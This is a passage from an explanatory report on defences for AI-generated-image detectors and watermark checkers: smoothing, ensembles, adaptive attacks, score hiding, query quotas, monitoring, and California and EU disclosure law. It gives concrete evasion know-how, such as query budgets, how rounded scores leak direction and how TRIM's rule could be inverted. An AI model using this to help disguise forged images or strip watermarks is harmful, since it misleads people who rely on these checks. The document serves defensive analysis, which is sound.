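Smoothing works only if the detector still works on the noisy copies. A σ of 0.25 means noise with a standard deviation of 64 pixel levels. Cohen and colleagues' object classifier, trained on noisy pictures, was right on 67% of ImageNet photographs at that strength and on 44% at σ = 1.0. They argue that larger images tolerate more noise because their content stays recognisable. This holds for visible objects, but a trace of one or two levels is no easier to find in the noise of a larger picture.

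*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (Goli and Farnia, 2024) proposes grouping pixels to try to keep images clearer under noise. This improves the certificates for object classifiers, but it would presumably also remove fine detail that many AI-image detectors use.

Even much weaker noise hurts detectors. *AIGI-26* (2026), a benchmark of modern generators, added noise with σ between 0.01 and 0.05, or about 3 to 13 levels, and found that it affected nearly all the detectors tested. Blur reduced the accuracy of one of them, MAFDNet, from about 88% to 60% at a radius of one pixel and to near chance at two. Noise also lowered the results of both detectors compared in *Unraveling Hidden Representations* (2025).

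The damage varies by detector, though. Mavali and colleagues tested detectors on heavily processed images, with noise at σ = 0.1 and other distortions. The AUROC of DRCT's ConvNeXt version fell from 0.856 to 0.468, while UnivFD's fell only from 0.914 to 0.897, so UnivFD would be a better candidate for smoothing. If it classified 90% of an image's noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.1, the certified radius would be 0.13, enough to cover one-level changes to about 0.7% of the pixels.

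*How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) raised its detector's mean accuracy by 2.0% by adding random noise during training, and by 2.4% with noise centred on the average of the image features. The second variant suggests that the noise was added to CLIP's features, not to the pixels. If so, the result is little evidence that pixel traces survive noise.

Watermarks are better suited to smoothing because a designer can train them to survive noise. For instance, the smoothed StegaStamp detector lost almost no accuracy under heavy compression.

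### Combining detectors

A service can run several detectors and combine their scores. This helps most against a transfer attack prepared on one substitute detector, provided the service's detectors are different enough. In *RAID*'s table, a perturbation computed on UnivFD left Corvi's detector with an AUROC of 0.93, so a service using both would still have had one good score. Two CLIP detectors would have failed together, and the same applies to reconstruction-based detectors because, as Demchenko and colleagues point out, they all share one principle.

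The attacker can respond by preparing the perturbation on a similarly varied pool, but this can be difficult. *Vulnerabilities in AI Generated Image Detection* reports that a standard ensemble attack computed on a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a frequency-based detector fooled them only 9.7%, 20.6% and 72.9% of the time, respectively. When the pool was three convolutional networks, the rates were 56% to 76%. The paper suggests that frequency-based detectors have very different decision boundaries from the others, so averaging the outputs weakens the attack.

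This is weaker support for mixed ensembles than it seems, because the same paper found that the method behind this attack performs poorly on AI-image detectors for a technical reason explained in the next part. Mavali and colleagues' ensemble attack used a different method and defeated both CLIP and convolutional detectors that it had not used as substitutes.

If a service combines three detectors and answers "AI" whenever any of them does, removal becomes harder, because an AI image has to get past all three, but forgery becomes easier, because a photograph has to fool only one. Requiring all three to agree has the opposite effects. The first rule also flags more photographs by mistake. If each detector independently flags 5% of photographs, the service flags 14%. To get back to 5%, each detector may flag only 1.7%, and so each misses more AI images. Ordinary edits weakened both rules in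 the Succinct Labs test.

Combining detectors does not stop query attacks, because the attacker can search against the combination as if it were a single detector. It may make the search longer. If the service uses the highest score, lowering one detector's score stops helping once another's is higher, so the attacker has to bring them all down.

### Randomising the input

A service can also randomly resize, crop or blur each upload before scoring it. This does little against the best transfer attacks, because the attack with varied inputs already applies similar random changes while computing the perturbation.

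Random processing has more effect on score-based attacks because the same picture no longer gets the same score every time. In the three-value example, the attacker estimated the gradient from score differences as small as 0.002. If random processing made each score vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the attacker would need about 800 queries for each of the four pictures, or 3,200 instead of four, to average the noise down to half that difference. But changing the values by 0.1 instead of 0.01 makes the differences about ten times as large, so eight queries per picture are enough, or 32 in total.

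Randomness in the detector can even help an attacker who sees only verdicts. If an AI image passes on one upload in ten, the attacker can keep uploading it until it passes. A service can prevent this by always processing the same image in the same way, but the attacker could then change one pixel to get a new random result. A majority vote over many random versions of the image works better, but takes more computation for every upload.

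### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence that withstands one attack may fail against others. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attackers later broke many defences that had looked effective when published. Researchers therefore test a defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of how the defence works.

Feature squeezing compares a detector's outputs for the original picture and a simplified copy. Testing this defense against only one attack can be misleading. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with CNNSpot on ProGAN images, the defended detector classified 98% of images correctly under the PGD attack, but only 4% under C&W and 0.4% under AutoAttack.

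A weak attack can also make an undefended detector look strong. *Vulnerabilities in AI Generated Image Detection* found that a simple iterative gradient attack with full access to CNNSpot fooled it 52% of the time. PGD, which differs only in starting from a random point within the budget, succeeded 78% of the time. The detector's gradient was close to zero at the unaltered image, so the simpler attack had little to follow. A random first step avoids this problem. A third attack, which uses momentum, had the same problem, and adding a random first step raised its average success rate from 40.4% to 58.6%. The momentum attack is the basis of the weak ensemble result above.

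Some defences fail even before attackers adapt to them. Diffusion purification adds noise to an uploaded image and then uses an image generator to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation too. Jiang and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy on unattacked images to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE, because passing every image, real or not, through a generator also removed the differences these detectors measure.

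Published tests don't always include an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the detector being tested. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), which introduces a new detector, considers attackers who regenerate a picture or prepare perturbations using substitute models, and it labels its tests of ordinary image degradation as non-adaptive. *RAID* offers its ready-made perturbations as a screening test, which can show that a detector is not robust, but a detector that passes may still be vulnerable to an adaptive attack.

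Zhang and colleagues did test their own defence, TRIM, against adaptive attacks. TRIM needs no retraining. It first checks whether the detector's confidence is unusually high or low, because white-box attacks tend to produce extreme scores and query attacks tend to stop near the threshold. If the confidence falls outside a set range, TRIM treats the image as an attack and reverses the verdict. Otherwise it blurs, crops and flips the image at random, and reverses the verdict if the score changes too much.

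Across four detectors and six attacks, TRIM's accuracy on attacked images averaged 92% on ProGAN and 84% on GenImage. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 to 10 percentage points. The adaptive attacks kept the detector's confidence within the normal range, either by limiting pixel changes to 1/255 or by stopping as soon as the verdict flipped. Against these attacks, with CNNSpot as the detector, the first step alone classified 19% of ProGAN images correctly, while both steps together classified 91% correctly. The full defence's lowest accuracy was 58%, for UnivFD on GenImage.

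Both adaptive attacks target the first step, and neither is designed to keep the score stable under the blurring and cropping of the second. TRIM's rule may also allow another attack, which Zhang and colleagues did not include. An attacker who knows the rule could perturb an AI image to raise the detector's confidence that it is AI. If the confidence rose above the permitted range, TRIM would treat the image as an attacked photograph and change the verdict to "real".

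## What a public service can limit, and what the law requires it to offer

A detector's operator can change how it scores pictures, and can also limit what outsiders learn from it and how often they may query it. These limits work with any detector and cost little, but they only affect attackers who rely on queries. If an attacker computes a perturbation on substitute detectors before uploading anything, the operator can at most stop them from checking whether it worked.

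### What the answer shows

A service that hides its score and returns only "AI" or "real" forces attackers to use verdict-only methods. Early ones needed at least 18 times as many queries as the score-based SimBA on the same object classifier, but attacks like FBA2D, which start from a substitute detector's perturbation, have narrowed the gap. Hiding the score doesn't hinder a forger who uploads one portrait after another until one passes, because this requires only the verdict. To hide the score fully, the operator also has to remove everything else that varies with it, such as separate scores for each family of generators and maps of suspicious regions.

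Honest users lose useful information when a detector returns only a label. At a threshold of 0.9, pictures that score 0.89 and 0.02 both come back as "real", although an insurer would want to recheck the first. Business customers also need the score to choose their own threshold, which Hive advises its customers to do.

Rounding the score barely affects honest users, because nobody deciding whether to trust a picture needs the third decimal place. It doesn't slow attackers much, because they can make larger changes to their test pictures until the rounded score moves. These changes can be visible, since only the detector will see the test pictures.

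Even very coarse rounding reveals more than a verdict. In the three-value example, the AI image has a score of 0.69, and the verdict flips when z falls from 0.8 to 0. If the service rounds to the nearest tenth, the user sees 0.7, which changes to 0.6 once z falls below 0.62. An attacker moving in the right direction sees the score change after covering less than a quarter of the distance to the threshold. The attacker can search along any rounding step in the same way as the boundary between verdicts, and the nearest step is usually much closer.

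Answering "unsure" for middling scores can reduce errors, but it leaves some pictures without a verdict. If the detector that scored ten AI images and twenty photographs answers "unsure" for scores between 0.3 and 0.65, five of the thirty pictures get no verdict. Compared with a single threshold of 0.5, it misses one AI image instead of two and wrongly flags one photograph instead of two.

The "unsure" band makes it harder for an attacker to get a "real" verdict but easier to avoid an "AI" one. The linear detector gave one picture a score of 87%, and an average change of 0.64 levels per value lowered it to 50%. Getting below 30%, for a "real" verdict, takes 0.93 levels, but getting below 65%, for "unsure", takes only 0.43. The band therefore helps only if people treat "unsure" as a reason to investigate. It matters less against a transfer attack that uses its whole budget to push the score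 as low as it can. Sightengine's mean score on *RAID*'s perturbed images was 0.01, far below any sensible band.

### Who may ask, and how often

Requiring a login lets a service count each person's queries, though it does not slow an attack by itself. Google's SynthID Detector requires a Google, OpenAI or Apple account, according to Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available*. Without accounts, a service can count queries only by something like a network address, which a whole office may share and an attacker can change. But a login also takes anonymity away from honest users. A journalist's source checking a leaked photograph may not want a company to know which account uploaded it.

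The login lets Google enforce a daily quota. The Polish magazine Wprost reports that each user of the SynthID Detector gets about 10 checks a day, and that Google says the limit is meant to hinder people from testing ways to remove watermarks. Google also limits watermark checks in its Gemini app to about 10 images in any 24 hours, with separate limits for video and audio.

The table shows how long one account would need to make the queries under such a limit. The second column gives query counts from the laboratory attacks and worked examples, and the last two give the time at 10 checks a day and at 100 a day, the number that Hive and Illuminarty allowed Guo and colleagues.

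| Attack | Queries | At 10 a day | At 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading new portraits until one passes, if the detector catches 90% | 10 on average | 1 day | less than a day |
| Searching among ordinary edits, on an easily fooled detector | 120 | 12 days | 2 days |
| Verdict-only attack helped by a substitute detector | 500 | 50 days | 5 days |
| Removing a learned watermark | 2,000 | 200 days | 20 days |
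| Recovering a fixed watermark pattern, image of 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 41 years | 4 years |

A 50-day delay would ruin an attack that relies on breaking news. The fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon affected the stock market only briefly, so a forger who needed seven weeks to disguise it would have been too late. The same delay would only inconvenience someone preparing a false identity or a forged document for a later court case. Quotas hardly affect the forger in the first row, who will accept any convincing portrait.

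The figures also assume one account. Fifty accounts can send 500 queries in a day, so how well a quota works depends on how hard it is to open more accounts. A group with 100 accounts would finish the attack in the last row in about five months, and could then remove or forge that watermark on any picture. Avoiding a fixed pattern protects a watermark better than relying on the quota.

Ten checks a day are usually enough for a person with one doubtful picture if one checker covers the likely sources, but often it doesn't. Engadget describes a Meta web tool that recognises images from the company's latest image models, but not from its earlier models or from other companies. Someone who doesn't know where a picture came from may have to try several checkers, each with its own access rules.

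The strictest control is to admit only selected professionals, as Google did with a waitlist until October 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. This blocks nearly all query attacks by strangers, although one stolen or misused account gives an attacker the richer answers that professionals receive. It also excludes the people with the most personal reasons to check a picture, such as someone shown in it.

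### Comparing new uploads with earlier ones

Query monitoring looks for long runs of pictures that differ only slightly, which most query attacks produce. For each upload, the service computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes little when the picture changes little. It compares this fingerprint with stored ones and counts the close matches. One match isn't enough to suggest an attack, since people often upload the same picture twice. Once the matches pass a set number, the service can refuse to answer, suspend the account or give every near-copy the same answer as the first upload.

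Query monitoring can detect both score-based and verdict-only attacks. One published system needed 45 queries on average to recognise an attack, and most of these attacks send far more. Monitoring misses forgers who upload a different portrait each time, and transfer attackers, who upload only once.

The operator has to decide how long to store fingerprints and whose uploads to compare. At 10 checks a day, an attacker sends the 45th query on the fifth day, so a system that deletes fingerprints after 24 hours would never find enough matches. A quota therefore makes monitoring harder in one respect, by spreading the evidence over weeks.

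A service can easily compare uploads within one account, since 10 checks a day for 50 days produce only 500 fingerprints. But an attacker can divide the queries among accounts, and the service can then connect them only by comparing every upload with everyone else's. According to Wprost, SynthID checks in Google's Gemini app, search engine and Chrome browser total about a million a day. A service of that size that kept fingerprints for 50 days would compare each upload with 50 million of them. If two unrelated pictures matched by accident once in a billion comparisons, about one upload in twenty would have an accidental match.

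Real matches between honest users are a bigger problem. When a picture goes viral, thousands of people may check it within hours, in different sizes and with different amounts of compression. If the service compares uploads across accounts, this resembles an attack spread over many of them. Even a single careful user can upload several near-copies. Google's help page advises cropping screenshots tightly around the image, and the SynthID Detector's website asks for the best-quality copy available, so someone following this advice might upload a screenshot, a cropped version and then the original file.

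Giving all near-copies the same answer prevents an attacker from measuring the effect of small changes, but it can also make the service miss AI edits. A user might upload a genuine photograph and then a version in which an AI tool has replaced one face. The two pictures could be similar enough to match, and the service would then return "not detected" for the altered one as well.

Researchers have defeated several published monitoring systems, so an operator can expect monitoring to make a query attack harder but not to reliably stop it.

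### Checking without showing the content

Monitoring also requires the service to process what people upload, and some users cannot allow that. Luan and colleagues designed VOW, a system for checking text watermarks, for organisations that want to examine confidential material such as internal reports and unpublished code. Uploading these files would expose them to the company that runs the detector, and the organisation could not verify the detector's result.

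In the kind of watermark that VOW uses, a secret key and the preceding words determine which possible next words are green and which are red. The generator chooses green words more often than it otherwise would, and the detector counts them. In VOW, the user's computer splits the text into pairs, each made of a word and the few words before it, and disguises each pair with a random number. The service applies its secret key to the disguised pairs and returns the results, along with a proof that it used the key it had committed to. The user's computer removes the disguise, identifies the green words and calculates the verdict. The service learns only how many pairs it processed.

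VOW detected 99.4% of watermarked texts of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) at a nominal false positive rate of one in 100,000. It flagged six of a million unmarked texts.

This design rules out most of the controls above. The service cannot detect near-copies because it never receives the text or any fingerprint of it. It cannot hide the score either, because the user learns the colour of every pair. If a text has 200 pairs and chance alone would make half of them green, the detector needs at least 131 green pairs to flag the text at the same false positive rate. A verdict-only service would give the same answer for 130 green pairs as for 100, but a VOW user knows the exact count and which words to replace. The proof also prevents the service from giving a suspected attacker a false or deliberately vague answer. The service can still refuse to answer, or limit how many pairs an account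 may submit.

Luan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They treat a positive result as evidence of a text's origin only if the writer did not use the detector's feedback to assemble the text. That assumption is reasonable when an organisation examines its own files, but not on a public page where anyone may be trying to forge a mark. VOW handles only text, but an image checker that similarly hid uploads from its operator would have the same conflict with query monitoring.

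### What California requires

Luan and colleagues also explain that people can't detect a secret-key watermark without the key. If the law requires that people be able to detect AI content, the company with the key will in practice have to run a service that answers their queries, and attackers can use that service too.

California's original AI Transparency Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), required providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free, public detection tool. An October 2025 amendment delayed the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, as the law firm Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports. The governor signed a further amendment, Senate Bill 1000, on 30 September 2026, and it applied at once. The new wording, published by the news organisation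 CalMatters (2026), calls the tool a "disclosure verification tool".

The table compares the terms that matter most for query attacks.

| | Original act | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must offer a tool | Providers of generative systems with over 1 million monthly users | Providers of any generative system open to the public in California |
| Reasons for limiting access | Demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of the generative system | The same, and misuse of the tool for malicious purposes |
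| Personal information | No collection from users, except contact details that they volunteer with feedback | Nothing beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the act, except to contact users who agree |
| Uploaded content | No storage for longer than necessary | No separate rule, but the limit on personal information also covers uploads |
| Using another company's tool | No provision | Allowed if the tool meets the act's conditions |

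The act requires a provider's tool only to detect whether the provider's own system made or altered a picture, so no one has to offer a passive detector for AI images in general. A company that sells such a detector but has no image generator has no duty under the act.

The amended act lets a provider impose "reasonable limitations on access" to prevent malicious misuse of the detection tool itself, which fits Google's reported reason for its quota. This new ground matters for watermark checkers because, under the original wording, a company would have had to argue that people who probe the checker put its generative system at risk. That argument is debatable, since someone can strip a watermark from a picture without harming the generator. The act does not specify how many checks a day are reasonable.

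The limits on personal information are harder to reconcile with the controls. A provider may not require personal information for access beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the act. An email address or account name would normally count as personal information, so a mandatory login would normally have to meet that test. A provider could argue that a quota cannot work without accounts, but the act permits quotas without requiring them, so a provider could comply without one.

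Query monitoring raises the same difficulty. A service that stores fingerprints by account for 50 days keeps a record of what each person checked, and many uploads show identifiable people. The original act banned storing any uploaded content for longer than necessary, a rule the new wording drops. But Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new restrictions on personal information as broader, because they also cover its use, sale and sharing. Anonymous fingerprints kept apart from accounts would probably be easier to defend. The service could still notice a run of near-copies, but it could not tell who was sending them.

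The technology industry group TechNet made a related objection before the bill passed. It said the bill restricts operational data that companies need to maintain and improve their tools, according to *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis for lawmakers by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. TechNet would support the bill only if it was amended. The final text kept the phrase "strictly necessary."

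Other terms make automated queries easier. The tool has to accept links as well as files, and it has to support technology, including an application programming interface (API), that lets people use it without visiting the provider's website. Newsrooms and attackers could then build the check into their own software, but a quota of 10 checks a day would make the interface nearly useless to both.

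The act also requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. The public tool works against this aim, because anyone trying to remove a mark can use it to check whether they have succeeded. The bill's author had warned in the committee's analysis that some marking methods could not yet withstand adversarial exploitation.

Providers that are now allowed to use another company's checker have an incentive to share one. A shared checker would let users check several companies' images in one place, but it would also let attackers concentrate on a single target. A weakness in a shared watermark would affect every company that uses it.

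Small companies probably gain most from the option, since they lost their exemption when the one-million-user threshold was removed. In August, before the latest amendment, TechInformed reported a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. At that rate, a company that went 30 days without a tool would owe $150,000.

### What the European Union requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that machines can detect it. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty applies from 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

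The code, written by independent experts and published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary. Its section on marking and detection commits providers that sign to offer a way to detect their marked content, free of charge in principle. Forensic detection, which looks for unintended traces as passive detectors do, is optional. The Commission says the code adds no obligations beyond those in the AI Act. A company that signs can expect regulators to focus on whether it follows the code, which makes enforcement more predictable.

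Neither the California act nor the code therefore requires a public passive detector, so operators of services like Hive's free upload page can restrict, charge for or close them without breaching either. The law mainly affects watermark checkers, which companies now have to open to the public, at least in California. Most published query attacks on AI-image detectors, though, have targeted passive ones.

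The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years because marking and detection are changing quickly.

### Open or restricted access

The argument for restricting access is that a public checker gives attackers the same answers it gives honest users. This helps even forgers who don't use repeated queries to find their pixel changes. They can make the changes using substitute models, test the image on the checker before using it, and try other substitutes if it fails. Even with a quota of 10 checks a day, this reduces their risk of being caught on the first attempt.

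Limiting queries protects a "detected" result better than a "not detected" one, which is weak evidence anyway. The reliability of a "detected" result depends on how hard the mark is to forge, and query limits make it harder to learn how to add the mark to a genuine photograph.

But forgers may not need the checker at all. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a simpler method, in which a forger feeds a real picture into an AI system and gets it back unchanged except for a genuine watermark. Limits on the checker cannot prevent this, but the generator's operator might prevent some cases by refusing to mark pictures that its system has barely changed. California's amended act leaves room for this, because it does not require providers to mark pictures that their systems altered only by "minor modifications" such as cropping, resizing and changes of brightness.

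A photographer whose genuine picture gets flagged as AI-generated has the strongest claim to access to the detector. An accuser can upload the picture, publish the result and leave the photographer to explain it. If only selected professionals could use the detector, the photographer would have to find one willing to help. Public access at least lets the photographer repeat the check and test the original camera file.

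But the verdict alone may not be enough for a defence. In the case of the MP's guide dog, the map from the professional version of Google's tool made a false positive more plausible, but the public version gives no map for images. A public map would also help people who want to remove watermarks. A service could instead give the map on request to a person disputing a result, after staff had reviewed the case. A photographer disputing one result could probably accept the delay, which would make the process too slow for an attacker who needs hundreds of answers.

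Other parts of California's law may eventually give photographers better evidence. The committee's analysis describes the state's plan as labelling AI content as fake, labelling much real content as real, and displaying both labels online. Large online platforms have new duties from January 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices from January 2028. Photographers with a record made by the camera would not have to rely only on the absence of a watermark, though older pictures will have no such record.

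Fact-checkers have to check many pictures, often quickly. Ten checks a day might be enough for one news story, but not for a campaign in which dozens of politicians post pictures every day. Fact-checkers' work can also benefit users of the public tool, which is a good argument for giving them generous access. For example, Google added the "Unsure" answer within days of hearing from Full Fact.

Independent testing suffers most from quotas. To show with 95% confidence that a checker's false positive rate is below 0.1%, a researcher has to upload about 3,000 genuine photographs without a single false alarm. With a quota of 10 a day, this takes 300 days, during which the operator may replace the model. If there is a false alarm, the researcher needs even more photographs.

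Testing resistance to attack takes even longer. Gesny and Giboulot allowed 2,000 queries for each of 200 photographs, or up to 400,000 queries for one watermark. At 10 queries a day, that many would take almost 110 years on a public checker. An attacker disguising one picture would need 200 days to make 2,000 queries. The quota slows researchers far more than attackers because researchers need many pictures to measure a success rate, while an attacker can commit fraud with one.

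An operator could avoid this by giving vetted researchers a much larger quota while returning only verdicts. At 1,000 checks a day, the false positive test would take three days. The attack test would still take more than a year, so researchers would need a higher limit or a copy of the checker under a confidentiality agreement. A copy would also allow white-box tests, but a leak would give attackers the same access.
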